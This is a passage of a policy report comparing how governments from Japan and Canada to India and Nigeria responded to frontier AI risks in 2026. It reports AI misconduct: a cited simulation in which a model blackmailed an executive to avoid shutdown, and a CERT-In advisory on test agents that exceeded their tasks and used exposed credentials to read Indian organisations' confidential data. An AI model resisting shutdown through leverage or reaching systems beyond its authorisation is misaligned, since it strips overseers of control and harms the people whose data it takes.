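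Chatham House and Iradukunda are partly measuring different kinds of influence. A government in Asia or Latin America can decline to copy the AI Act while its citizens use models that a developer tested under the European Code. The Union's influence over legislators elsewhere has been disappointing, as Chatham House says, but its influence over a handful of companies may last as long as they want European customers. The October requests directly test its influence over companies, because two American companies are being asked to account for experiments that went wrong outside the Union.

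## Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia

Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia each have a public body that tests or studies advanced AI. Unlike the European Commission, none of these bodies can order a developer to change or withdraw a model. Four of the five are treaty allies of the United States and Singapore is a close defence partner, so they can hope for warnings and access to restricted models that most countries will not get. Japan's reaction to the events of 2026 is the easiest to follow because its ministers announced each step.

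### Japan before Mythos

Japan founded its AI Safety Institute in February 2024, three months after the Bletchley summit. Twelve ministries and agencies take part, including the defence ministry, the police and the National Security Secretariat, according to a July profile by the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026). The institute's staff work inside a state technology agency, and its executive director, Akiko Murakami, is also a senior executive at the insurer Sompo. The institute describes its role as supporting government and industry. Much of its published work consists of guides, for example on how a company can attack its own model to find weaknesses.

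Japan's AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, gives the government little power over AI companies. Article 16 lets officials study AI trends and cases of harm, then offer companies guidance and advice. Companies have a general duty to cooperate, but the Act contains no fines and gives no one the power to halt a model.

In December 2025 Japan's government drafted its first AI Basic Plan under the Act. The draft called for the institute to double its staff "immediately" from about 30, The Legal Wire reported. That would still leave it much smaller than the British institute. The draft mentioned criminal misuse and disinformation, but proposed dealing with them to "dispel the public's concerns", according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety*. At that stage Japan was expanding its institute mainly so that people would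 trust AI enough to use it.

### Japan's response, from April to November 2026

Japan's first prominent response to Claude Mythos Preview came from the ministers and officials who supervise banks. On April 24 Satsuki Katayama, the minister for finance and financial services, announced a joint working group with the financial industry on the risks from Mythos and similar models. The governor of the Bank of Japan and the heads of the stock exchange group and the three largest banks attended the meeting that approved it, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Set up Panel to Address Risks from Claude Mythos* (2026). By May 12 the group had 36 members, including internet banks, according to Okasaka's *Japan's bank regulator sets up forum to counter Mythos-powered cyber threats* (2026). Starting with the banks made sense because Japan's financial regulator already supervises them and can order them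 to fix weak systems, whereas no Japanese office has comparable authority over an AI developer.

Japanese Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi called the search for software flaws "a race against time" on May 14, after the head of the ruling party's cybersecurity group brought her proposals. She said she was ordering concrete measures (Jiji Press, *Responding to Mythos "Race Against Time"*, 2026).

Japan also needed the model itself, and turned to the American government for access. Katayama said on May 22 that Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, had told her of plans to give the Japanese government and Japanese companies access within two weeks of their May 12 meeting, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon* (2026). Japan was thus relying on a foreign official's word for access to a private company's product. The June export controls on two newer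 Anthropic models gave even a close ally reason to doubt how long such access would last.

The government then rewrote its plan. It published a draft revision on June 19, only about six months after the original, and highlighted the growing risk of cyberattacks that exploit AI (Jiji Press, *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks*, 2026). The cabinet approved the new version on July 14. Four of the commitments in Japan's Cabinet Office's *Summary of the Japan's Second AI Basic Plan* (2026) concern security:

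- The AI Safety Institute will build up its technical ability to assess models and to share information in a crisis, and the government will create a way to turn its results into policy and regulation.
- A programme called Project YATA-Shield will help operators of critical infrastructure and improve the country's ability to find and repair software flaws.
- Officials will use Article 16 more actively and keep the AI Promotion Act itself under review.
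- Japan will seek "AI Sovereignty" in partnership with like-minded countries.

The last commitment extends Japan's existing policy on economic security. Under a 2022 law, the government subsidises domestic supplies of goods it considers critical, including chips and cloud computing. The new plan aims for both "strategic autonomy", which means relying less on others, and "strategic indispensability", which means supplying something others cannot easily replace. Japan is better placed to achieve the second than most states without a frontier AI developer, because it is strong in industrial robots and in chipmaking machines and materials. But most of the plan, including its first pillar, is about getting companies, schools and local governments to use AI.

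Takaichi's most recent statement on the subject came on November 9, when she spoke online to a meeting hosted by the French government and said that advanced AI posed new security challenges such as cyberattacks and loss of control (*Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting*, 2026). She did not sign the meeting's declaration (Ziegler, *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*, 2026), although the Tokyo developer Sakana AI did.

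*Japan Unveils Cybersecurity Package to Combat AI-Assisted Attacks* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a $63 million package, made public on November 10, that includes a team to test systems for flaws with the help of AI, stronger threat intelligence and faster incident response. All three measures deal with cyberattacks, and none obviously deals with the loss of control that Takaichi had named the day before. Japan also planned to ask American AI companies for early access to data on software vulnerabilities, according to iTnews' *Japan to seek early access to software vulnerability data from US AI firms*. This data would be useful whether or not Japan had the models, because a bank, for example, needs to know about a flaw in its software before attackers do.

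The government went from Katayama's first meeting to the package in less than seven months, which is quick for a national government. The result was a change of policy, a promise of access and a budget, but no new duty for the companies that build the models. The government's ambitions for the industry grew over the same period, and by late November it was preparing to declare that Japan would become the leading AI nation after the United States and China (*Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China*, 2026).

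### Canada

A year before Mythos, Canadian security officials had discussed dangers more extreme than hacking. On March 26, 2025, the Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a workshop in Ottawa with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank. About 30 people, including security and intelligence officials, worked through five scenarios for 2030, from a halt in AI progress to a superintelligence that nobody controls. *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota's report on the workshop, urges governments to start preparing immediately. Its recommendations include preventing anyone from developing artificial general intelligence until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable.

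The report shows that officials had heard the argument, but not that they accepted it, because it does not necessarily reflect attendees' views. Official warnings were narrower. In 2024 the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's signals intelligence agency, warned that AI was helping criminals and state-sponsored hackers.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute, created in November 2024, is part of the industry department and has a budget of C$50 million over five years. It mostly pays for research. By late 2025 it had started 13 projects with the National Research Council, on subjects such as deepfakes, robots and the risks of autonomous agents, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025). It also funds outside academics through the research organisation CIFAR. Two larger academic projects, launched in November 2025, study fake evidence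 in the courts and AI models' bias against some dialects. Both are worthwhile, but they have little to do with the "cybersecurity and national security" that CIFAR named at the launch as priorities for the government's own research.

The institute's mandate includes testing models. When it launched, a senior official told The Logic that the government was still deciding whether to seek access to models before their release. The institute has since signed an agreement with Cohere, a Canadian developer whose models are below the frontier. The institute cannot compel companies to do anything. A bill that would have regulated high-impact AI systems died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

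Canada has spent far more on reducing its dependence on foreign AI than on its safety institute. In April 2026 it announced plans to invest in AI sovereignty, partly for national security (Global Government Forum, *Governments of UK and Canada announce plans to secure AI sovereignty*, 2026). The national strategy that followed in June lists sovereignty among the public's concerns, along with jobs, privacy and trust (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, 2026). By the end of October the government had a $1.6 billion stake in Cohere, worth 32 times the safety institute's five-year budget, and a promise that the company would stay Canadian. A new government plan, reported that month, puts economic security at the centre of decisions about innovation (Kervin, *What Canada's new security policy means for innovators*, 2026).

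Canada's policy has changed most in diplomacy since the summer's testing incidents. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, gathered ministers from like-minded countries on September 18, and three days later Prime Minister Mark Carney signed a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the United Nations. On September 23, Solomon told reporters that Canada was "advocating alongside our partners" on AI safety (Karadeglija, *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety*, 2026).

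The agreement Solomon renewed in London on October 13 may have more practical effect. The British and Canadian institutes will exchange information on frontier models, explore swapping staff and coordinating tests, and use Five Eyes intelligence channels for sensitive reports, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). Canada can learn much this way about models it has not tested itself, as long as Britain continues to have access to them.

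Canada was also the only one of the five states to be a first signatory of the declaration that Takaichi did not sign. The other first signatories were Bahrain, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and more governments can still join. The declaration covers cyber, biological, chemical and nuclear misuse as well as loss of control. Signatories commit to ensuring that developers comply with safety standards "under the oversight" of national authorities (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). No Canadian authority has the legal power to oversee a frontier developer in that way, so keeping this commitment would probably require a new law.

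Solomon's most recent proposal is a global safety board for AI, which he said on December 3 that Canada urgently needed. He and Carney have been promoting the idea to other governments as a "global technology stability board" (Global News, *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board*, 2026).

### Australia

Australia announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2025, instead of the advisory body it had planned in 2024, which many had expected to develop mandatory rules. Some supporters still hoped for enforcement. A union leader quoted in techpartner.news' *AI Safety Institute to ensure AI company compliance* welcomed its "capability to hold developers accountable". AAP reported that Tim Ayres, the industry minister, has since said the institute will stay inside the industry department and advise rather than regulate.

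The first dispute after Mythos was over funding. On April 30, 2026, the independent MP Kate Chaney complained that Australia's AI Safety Institute would receive only A$30 million over four years, and that its British equivalent had 16 times as much (Pearls and Irritations, *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*). She argued that Britain had been able to test Mythos because of its funding, while Australia had not been given the chance. Funding surely helps, because developers have little reason to send a model to people who cannot examine it properly. But Japan obtained its promise of access through a meeting of finance ministers, when its own institute was also small. Relations with Washington can evidently matter as much as the size of a country's institute.

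Australia's institute was working by July. In planning papers, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) gave priority to hiring technical experts who could begin assessing frontier models. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science and technology, said the institute's staff included former employees of the British institute and Google DeepMind, and that it had begun testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month. In May it had signed agreements with the British and Canadian institutes to share methods and information about risks. According to the department, it also has memorandums of understanding with frontier laboratories. It has joined international tests of whether AI agents leak data, commit fraud or create cyber threats.

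Charlton's July speech, *AI Safety Forum*, is the clearest Australian statement on loss of control. He said the "defining question of AI safety" was whether humans remain in control of what AI does. His evidence came from experiments, including a simulation in which a model blackmailed an executive in 96 per cent of trials to avoid being shut down. He stressed that nobody had observed such behaviour in the real world, and he wanted to act while the failures were still confined to the laboratory. By the end of July, the summer's testing incidents had begun to come to light.

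He also compared AI with aviation, saying that just as aircraft cannot fly without an airworthiness certificate, unaligned AI should not run critical infrastructure. However, the Australian institute cannot issue such a certificate for AI or stop the use of a model that fails. The government says existing regulators for medicines, consumer protection, workplaces and online safety will act within their own fields. These regulators know their fields well, but none is clearly responsible for a model that is dangerous in all of them at once. Within days of the speech, the law professor Kimberlee Weatherall called for more ambition (Weatherall, *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*, 2026).

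Australia already had strong powers over the users of AI before Mythos. In February 2025 it banned the Chinese company DeepSeek's products from government devices on the advice of its security agencies. A 2018 law on critical infrastructure also lets the government give orders to the operator of a power grid or data centre during a serious cyber incident and, as a last resort, send in its own cyber specialists.

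### South Korea

South Korea has the strongest AI law of the five. Its AI Basic Act, which parliament passed in December 2024, took effect on January 22, 2026. Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, maintain a process for handling safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. The ministry can demand documents, inspect premises and order a company to stop or correct a violation. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country whom officials can serve with orders.

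The maximum fine is only 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The computing threshold is ten times the European one, and officials reportedly acknowledged at the start that no existing model met all the criteria. An order to stop a service would worry a company like OpenAI much more than the fine, but the ministry has yet to show that it would issue one against a major American developer.

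Like the European law, the Act does not cover AI used only for national defence or national security. Korean security agencies therefore handle those uses separately, and much of their public concern has been about foreign suppliers. In February 2025 the National Intelligence Service accused DeepSeek of collecting excessive personal data, and several ministries blocked the app. President Lee Jae-myung took a broader view that September, when he chaired a United Nations Security Council debate on AI and international peace. His government also pays Korean companies to develop large models, which is a way to reduce dependence on foreign AI as well as an industrial policy.

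South Korea's AI safety institute opened in November 2024 inside a state electronics research institute, with plans for about 30 staff. The Act gives the institute a legal basis, which its British counterpart still lacks, but the institute only does research and testing and leaves enforcement to the ministry. On October 8 and 9, 2026, it held its first joint technical workshop with the Japanese institute, attended by thirty people. The Korean side presented its work on evaluating models and on attacking models that handle images and sound as well as text (春夏冬, *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合*, 2026). The workshop shows the institutes growing closer after the summer's incidents. The main duties in Korean law were already in place, and it is harder to point to a change in law or spending that Mythos caused.

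### Singapore

Singapore treats AI security mainly as a branch of cyber security. In October 2024 its Cyber Security Agency published guidelines on securing AI systems at each stage from design to disposal, and a year later it drafted an addendum on AI agents. In January 2026 the Infocomm Media Development Authority added a framework for companies that use agents. The framework advises companies to limit what an agent can access and to make specific people responsible for what it does.

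This advice was early and practical. A company that had followed it would have been better prepared for agents that get round technical controls. But it is voluntary and addressed mostly to organisations that use AI, which cannot see how a frontier developer trained the model. The binding powers are in the Cybersecurity Act, which lets officials investigate serious incidents and give directions to the owners of critical computer systems. Officials could order a power company to disconnect a dangerous agent, but the Act was not written to make the agent's developer repair it.

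Singapore's AI safety institute is based at a university centre that the government had set up earlier, in 2022, with S$50 million. Its specialities include testing how models behave in different languages, and it has led international exercises on this with Britain. These tests can expose security weaknesses, since a safeguard that works in English may fail in Malay or Tamil. Singapore has also used its good relations with America and China, hosting a conference in April 2025 that brought researchers from both countries together to agree on priorities for safety research, including how to keep control of advanced systems. All of this came before Mythos, and Singapore's public approach still relies on guidance and research.

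### Testing capacity and legal power

In most of these countries the ability to examine models has grown faster than the power to act on the results:

| State | Testing or research body | Published money or staff | Legal power over frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Institute in the industry department | C$50 million over five years | No dedicated law |
| Japan | Institute in a state technology agency | About 30 staff in late 2025, with a plan to double | Study, guidance and advice, without fines |
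| South Korea | Institute in a state research body | About 30 staff planned at launch | Duties for the largest systems, corrective orders and small fines |
| Singapore | Institute at a university | S$50 million for the host centre | No dedicated law |
| Australia | Institute in the industry department | A$30 million over four years | No dedicated law |

The Australian institute, like the British one, could only warn people about a dangerous model. If the developer released it anyway, Australian ministers would have to look for powers in laws written for medicines, consumer goods or infrastructure. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in the jurisdictions they studied lacked the power to act on its findings.

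South Korea is an exception, because parliament passed its law within weeks of the institute's opening and the ministry can issue orders. But the law requires developers to assess their own risks and does not require them to submit models to the institute for testing. If the institute found a danger that a developer had missed in its assessment, the ministry would have to decide whether missing it violated the law.

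Canada departs from it in another way. Its testing capacity has also grown slowly, and since September its leaders have put more visible effort into international agreements than into a laboratory or a law. Of the five, Japan is the most likely to close the gap soon, since its government promised in its July plan to turn test results into regulation and to review the Act. If the review leads to a binding duty, Japan will need officials who can tell whether a developer has complied, but the institute's planned staff of about 60 already have guides to write and models to assess.

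## India, Russia, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria

India, Russia, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria all have AI policies, but their governments have written mostly about things other than dangerous frontier models. India and Kenya have mainly wanted growth, Russia wants weapons and independence from the West, and Brazil's main AI bill is about citizens' rights. However, all of these states except Russia signed the Bletchley Declaration on misuse and loss of control in 2023. India has also turned to such risks more recently. Its cyber agency reported in October 2026 that AI agents under test had entered Indian organisations' systems without permission.

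### The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi

In February 2026 India hosted the fourth summit in the series that began at Bletchley Park, and the first in the Global South. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) credits it with a $200 billion boost to investment. Earlier summits had put much of their emphasis on frontier risks and safety commitments. India shifted the focus to what AI could do for economic growth and social inclusion, according to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

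The official text, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026), covers seven subjects, one of which is security. The others include affordable access to AI, skills, science and energy use. The signatories recognised "the importance of security in AI systems" and favoured voluntary measures led by industry and a shared collection of tools and benchmarks called the Trusted AI Commons. They did not mention cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (Daily Sabah, 2026) found no concrete commitments in the declaration.

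This helps explain why so many governments could endorse it. China signed it, as did the United States and Britain, which had refused to sign the Paris summit's statement a year earlier. Daily Sabah counted 86 countries and two international organisations, the embassy's version lists 89 endorsers, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a total of 91. The embassy's list includes Russia, Brazil and Kenya but not Nigeria, which may have been added later.

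### India's guidelines and its safety institute

The Indian IT ministry's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 set out seven principles, including "innovation over restraint", and concluded that the country did not yet need a separate AI law. The guidelines list loss of control and threats to national security among the risks of AI, but they are not legally binding.

India's government also has a safety institute, at least in name. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, announced it in January 2025 as a network of universities and research centres with no central laboratory. Twenty months later, the Hindustan Times opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) still called for one, and warned that if India waited, other countries would decide what AI safety means for the developing world. The announcement and the appeal are compatible, because a network can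 fund useful research on bias or deepfakes without employing anyone who could examine an unreleased frontier model, and the Indian institute has no public record of examining one. Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) reported in late September that the summer's incidents had renewed the debate over independent testing and binding oversight.

### India's search for access to Mythos

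As in Japan, financial authorities in India were among those who responded to Mythos. The Reserve Bank of India sent advisories to the firms it regulates, and a deputy governor, Swaminathan J, said the bank was fully equipped to handle the threat, according to Free Press Journal's *RBI Says It is Prepared for Cybersecurity Threats from Mythos AI*. The IT ministry was less confident and spent much of the summer trying to get access to the model.

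India's first worry was losing access to the AI models it already used. The government began planning AI infrastructure under domestic control after the American export controls of June 12 cut off two newer Anthropic models, according to Kumar's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*. On June 25 the ministry's most senior official, S. Krishnan, said in Washington that India had asked for assurances against abrupt cutoffs, which it wanted before building models such as Claude into its public digital systems. American officials replied that trusted partners would have consistent access, according to *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026), from the news agency ANI. That assurance has some value, but it doesn't bind the Commerce Department.

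By early July Krishnan was also asking to join Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted programme for defenders, so that India could "stress-test" its critical systems. Without waiting for an answer, CERT-In, India's national computer emergency response team, set up what officials called a war room, where staff used the models they could get to search for flaws.

It is hard to say how much India was missing without Mythos, because Krishnan's estimate changed meaning within ten days. On July 3 he said that existing models could do 60 to 70 per cent of the testing, according to Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026). By July 13 the estimate was that the substitutes had 60 to 70 per cent of Mythos's capabilities (*India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026)). No published test supports either figure. The remainder matters more than its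 size suggests, because an attacker with the best model would use the flaws that only that model can find. Japan had obtained a promise of access in May, while India, which is not a treaty ally of the United States, was still negotiating two months later.

### AI agents in Indian networks

On October 15, India's CERT-In published an advisory on AI acting outside human control, the clearest official account of this from any of the five governments. The advisory, which CERT-In rated "critical", describes two kinds of incident.

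AI developers told CERT-In, India's cybersecurity agency, that their models had exceeded their assigned tasks and reached the live systems of Indian organisations during research and evaluation. The agents found passwords and connection settings that the organisations had left exposed, for example in public code repositories, and used them to read business records, including personal data and confidential material. In separate operations, agents worked out and reused the same exposed credential. None of the organisations noticed. Every case came to light only after the developer's own internal review, according to The New Indian Express' *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert* (2026).

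The other kind was ordinary crime. In a financially motivated campaign against Indian organisations, attackers used open-source AI agents and cut the time between breaking in and doing damage from days to a few hours. Victims who fixed only some of the weaknesses suffered larger attacks within days.

CERT-In traced all these incidents to conventional weaknesses that a careful human intruder could also have exploited. The agents' technical skill is therefore less impressive, but their conduct is no less worrying, since nobody had told them to go there. CERT-In can tell Indian companies to stop publishing their passwords, and since 2022 it has required organisations to report many kinds of cyber incident within six hours of noticing them. But the deadline never starts if the victim doesn't notice the intrusion, and in these cases the Indian state depended on the goodwill of companies it does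 not regulate.

CERT-In and the government's cybercrime centre later warned banks and payment companies that AI-assisted attackers were making large unauthorised transfers (Free Press Journal's *I4C, CERT-In Warn Banks And Fintech Firms Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks*). In a second critical notice, dated November 20 and also listed in its *Advisories*, CERT-In reported that attackers were using automated tools against government bodies, research institutions and technology firms. Some of these tools analysed software updates to identify the flaws they fixed, then attacked systems that had not yet installed them. CERT-In has also published a blueprint for defending against AI-assisted attacks and guidelines for auditing the security of AI systems.

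### Towards an Indian AI law

Vaishnaw changed the government's position on legislation in the same month. Business Today's *‘Time has come’* (2026) reported on October 8 that he now wanted regulation and would publish a consultation paper. According to Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026), he called safety "the most important point", but the danger he described at length was deepfakes, and he expected industry to take the main responsibility for tackling the risks. Two weeks later he said AI's risks now justified a law. Only months earlier, the government had seen no need for a law covering every sector, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

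Vaishnaw had promised the consultation paper within a month. It had not appeared by December 6, when Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported the ministry's explanation. The excuse is plausible after such a year, but waiting for the models to stop changing would delay the paper for a long time.

India has spent more on reducing its dependence on foreign AI than on any other AI risk. The 103.7 billion rupee (just over $1 billion) IndiaAI Mission supports twelve startups that are building 20 models. On November 9 Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) quoted officials who said the government might ask critical departments to avoid foreign frontier models completely. The armed forces are already developing language models that run on isolated networks, and in October an Indian delegate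 told a United Nations committee that the country has a framework for judging whether military AI is trustworthy (Prokerala's *India developing safeguards for AI use in defence through framework for evaluation*).

One official told Business Standard that some domestic models had reached up to 80 per cent of the capacity of leading frontier models, but did not name a test. If that figure is too high, a ban on foreign models would protect defence departments from a cutoff but leave them with weaker tools for finding flaws in their own software. Krishnan had spent July trying to obtain the kind of model that his colleagues were proposing to exclude in November. The two policies are compatible if CERT-In uses foreign models to test systems and the ministries use Indian ones to run them, but officials have not publicly given that explanation.

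### Russia

Russian leaders have talked about AI in security terms for longer than almost anyone. In 2017 Vladimir Putin told schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would rule the world. The government adopted a national AI strategy in 2019 and revised it in February 2024, adding complaints that sanctions and unfriendly states were restricting Russia's access to technology. Putin has also objected to the values of foreign models, warning in 2023 that Western systems ignored or erased Russian culture. In November 2025 he described domestic models as a matter of sovereignty.

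Russia therefore recognises rivalry and dependence very clearly. Like China, it also fears that foreign chatbots will teach citizens opinions the government disapproves of. Its response relies on state companies. Sberbank, the largest bank, develops the GigaChat models and the defence group Rostec works on military uses, while the technology company Yandex has a smaller role because it has difficult relations with the authorities, according to The Geopost. Russia still depends partly on foreign models. Yandex has said that it trained one of its 2025 models starting from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. Nobody can withdraw a model that Russia has already downloaded, but Russian developers would still need someone else to publish the next one.

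Russia uses AI mainly as a weapon in its war against Ukraine. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, finds that Russia is gradually moving towards letting machines make decisions, particularly at the front. Autonomy is useful there because a drone that can recognise its own target keeps working when jamming cuts its link to the pilot. Russia was one of three states to vote against a United Nations resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2024.

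Russian forces and their supporters also use AI to deceive. *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (2026), from Hybrid CoE, a European centre that studies hybrid threats, treats Russia and China together as users of AI against foreign audiences. *Russia is integrating AI models into its cognitive warfare campaign against Ukraine*, from the Institute for the Study of War, reports that since June 2026 Russian sources have posted many videos altered to insert soldiers with flags into real footage of villages that Russian troops had not reached. The videos are meant to mislead analysts who use such footage to map the front line.

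Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council says Russian hackers now build AI into malware, as reported in The Record's *Ukraine says Russia is deploying AI-powered malware on the battlefield*. This malware uses a language model to write new commands during an attack. Ordinary malware carries its commands with it, so defenders can learn to recognise them. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has reason to stress the threat, but the technique is well documented. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described a program that got its commands from a Chinese open model over the internet.

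All of this is misuse risk for the people it is used against. Russian official texts discuss misuse mostly as something that foreigners might do to Russia, and they contain much less about loss of control. Russia has no publicly known body that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities or for evading oversight. It thus fits the description of a state that puts weapons and sovereignty first, although some of its policy is probably secret. The state armament programme, which sets out what the military will buy, is classified.

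### Brazil

Brazil's government has approached AI through rights and industrial policy. Its AI plan for 2024 to 2028, published under the slogan "AI for the good of all", proposed about 23 billion reais (roughly $4 billion) for computing power, training, public services and business innovation. Sovereignty is a theme of the plan, mostly in the sense of having Brazilian data and computers, and models in Portuguese.

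Brazil's main AI legislation is Bill 2338, which the Senate passed in December 2024. The Chamber of Deputies received it in March 2025, and in August 2026 Schwab and colleagues still described Brazil as legislating, ahead of several members of the G7 group of rich democracies. The Senate's version sorts AI systems by risk. It bans some uses, including autonomous weapons, and gives people the right to an explanation and to human review when a high-risk system makes a decision about them. It exempts systems built only for national defence. Companies could be fined up to 50 million reais or 2 per cent of turnover for each violation.

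The Senate's text would also require developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce foreseeable harms before offering the models in Brazil. Companies would have to report serious incidents, including disruption of critical infrastructure. Brazil would thus have a legal duty on frontier developers before Britain had one. The bill would cover a model that helped criminals shut down a power station, even though its drafters were mostly concerned with discrimination, privacy and copyright.

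Brazilian regulators have already shown that a rights law can stop a frontier developer. In July 2024 the data protection authority ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' posts to train its AI or pay a daily fine. Meta complied, and the authority lifted the ban about two months later, after the company agreed to tell users more and make it easier to object. But because the authority was protecting personal data, it would have had no obvious grounds to act if Meta had trained the same model lawfully and it turned out to be good at hacking into banks.

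### Kenya and Nigeria

Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers among the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied. Providers are the companies that supply a model or system, not the banks or hospitals that use it. Neither country has a frontier developer, and neither has presented these duties mainly as a defence against rival states or runaway AI.

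A digital economy bill before Nigeria's parliament at the start of 2026 would require suppliers of high-risk AI to submit yearly impact assessments. It would also let the regulator demand information or suspend a system it considers unsafe. Fines could reach 10 million naira (about $7,000) or 2 per cent of the company's annual revenue in Nigeria. Nigerian politicians proposed the power to suspend systems, which the British institute lacks, to protect consumers and help the digital economy grow.

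A draft has no legal force, and a law would be hard to enforce against a company with no office in Nigeria. Foreign companies can also threaten to leave. Nigeria's competition authority fined Meta $220 million in 2024 over its treatment of users' data, and after a tribunal upheld the fine in April 2025, Meta warned that it might withdraw Facebook and Instagram from the country. A large market can withstand such a threat better than a small one, but the threat would be harder to resist if hospitals or banks relied on the company's AI model.

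Kenya's national AI strategy for 2025 to 2030, launched in March 2025, concentrates on digital infrastructure, data and research. But Kenya was also the only African founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes, and it has taken part in the network's joint tests of AI agents. In August 2023, the interior minister invoked public safety to suspend Worldcoin, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman that scanned people's eyes in exchange for cryptocurrency. The government acted within days of the project's launch, though its concerns were about biometric data and money rather than a powerful model.

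These cases show that a state can regulate AI companies without calling AI a national security risk. Whether the rules would catch the gravest dangers depends on what regulators make providers assess. An impact assessment designed to find unfair lending decisions will not reveal that a model can help someone make a pathogen. Regulators could add questions about such dangers later, which would be easier than creating the power to require assessments.

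### Regional statements that name security

The African Union has discussed AI as a security matter more directly than most of its members have in their national strategies. Its Peace and Security Council, which decides on conflicts and peacekeeping, held a session on AI in June 2024 and a ministerial one in March 2025. Council members were concerned about disinformation, weapons and the use of AI by armed groups, and called for a common African position. These are mainly misuse risks, which several African governments already face in some form.

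The African Union's Continental AI Strategy, which ministers endorsed in July 2024, includes safety and security among the risks to reduce, but most of it is about using AI for development and building the skills and infrastructure to do so. The Africa Declaration on AI, signed in Kigali in April 2025, went further in that direction by proposing a $60 billion fund. Governments can treat AI as both a security risk and a tool for development without contradiction, because officials responsible for peacekeeping will naturally describe it differently from those responsible for broadband.

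Several regional statements on AI concern weapons rather than frontier models. Latin American and Caribbean states called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons in the Belén Communiqué of February 2023, and West African states did the same at Freetown in April 2024. In February 2025 defence ministers from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations agreed to cooperate on AI in defence. A ban on autonomous weapons would keep the use of force under human control, which is related to the concern about losing control of frontier models, but it would not require anyone to test whether a model can escape its developer's control.

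### Counting strategies, and three kinds of absence

*Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025) reports that more than 60 countries had published national AI strategies by 2025. The figure comes from earlier work, so it is best read as a minimum. The AI policy database of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, profiles 89 states, according to Schwab and colleagues, but a state can have a profile without having a strategy.

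A count of states with AI strategies is a poor measure of how governments view security. It includes both Russia, which is at war, and Kenya, which wants better data infrastructure. India's change of course in October 2026 would not have affected the count. The count also doesn't show whether a strategy is funded or binding. Azin and Zandhessami compared between 15 and 20 strategies and found that the more coherent ones firmly tied economic goals to innovation funding. They also found that ethical aims often lacked matching regulation.

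A state that appears to have no policy on AI as a security risk may be in one of three quite different situations:

| Situation | What outsiders can see | What would distinguish it |
|---|---|---|
| The state has no AI policy | No strategy, responsible ministry or budget for AI | General cyber or emergency laws may still apply to an AI incident |
| The state has an AI policy that leaves out security | A strategy about growth, skills or rights | Cyber agencies and central banks may be acting separately, as in India |
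| The state has a security policy that it does not publish | Little or nothing in official AI documents | Procurement, military units, officials' remarks and allies' accounts may reveal part of it |

Outsiders most often err by assuming that a government has no power to act against a dangerous model. A search for "AI strategy" in Brazil or Nigeria finds documents about development, and a hurried reader may miss the relevant power in a data protection law or a draft digital economy bill. The opposite mistake is to assume that a silent government must have a secret plan. That is a reasonable guess for Russia, which has a large intelligence service and uses AI every day in a war. It is a much weaker guess for a state with a small cyber team and no access to restricted models, because a classified plan still needs people who can carry it out.

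## How far apart the governments are, and what follows for those behind

No government described so far shows all five signs of recognition. The table compares seventeen of these governments as of early December 2026. "Partly" marks a doubtful entry, and "no" means nothing public meets the test, so a secret plan would not appear. "Operators" means officials can give orders to banks, power companies or data centres that use AI, but not to the developer of the model. The last column lists the main risks on which a government has spent money, assigned staff or made law, not those it has only talked about.

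| Government | Threat document | Testing body | Money | Legal power | Incident plan | Main risks acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Rivalry, misuse, dependence |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | Yes | Operators | Drafting | Misuse, loss of control |
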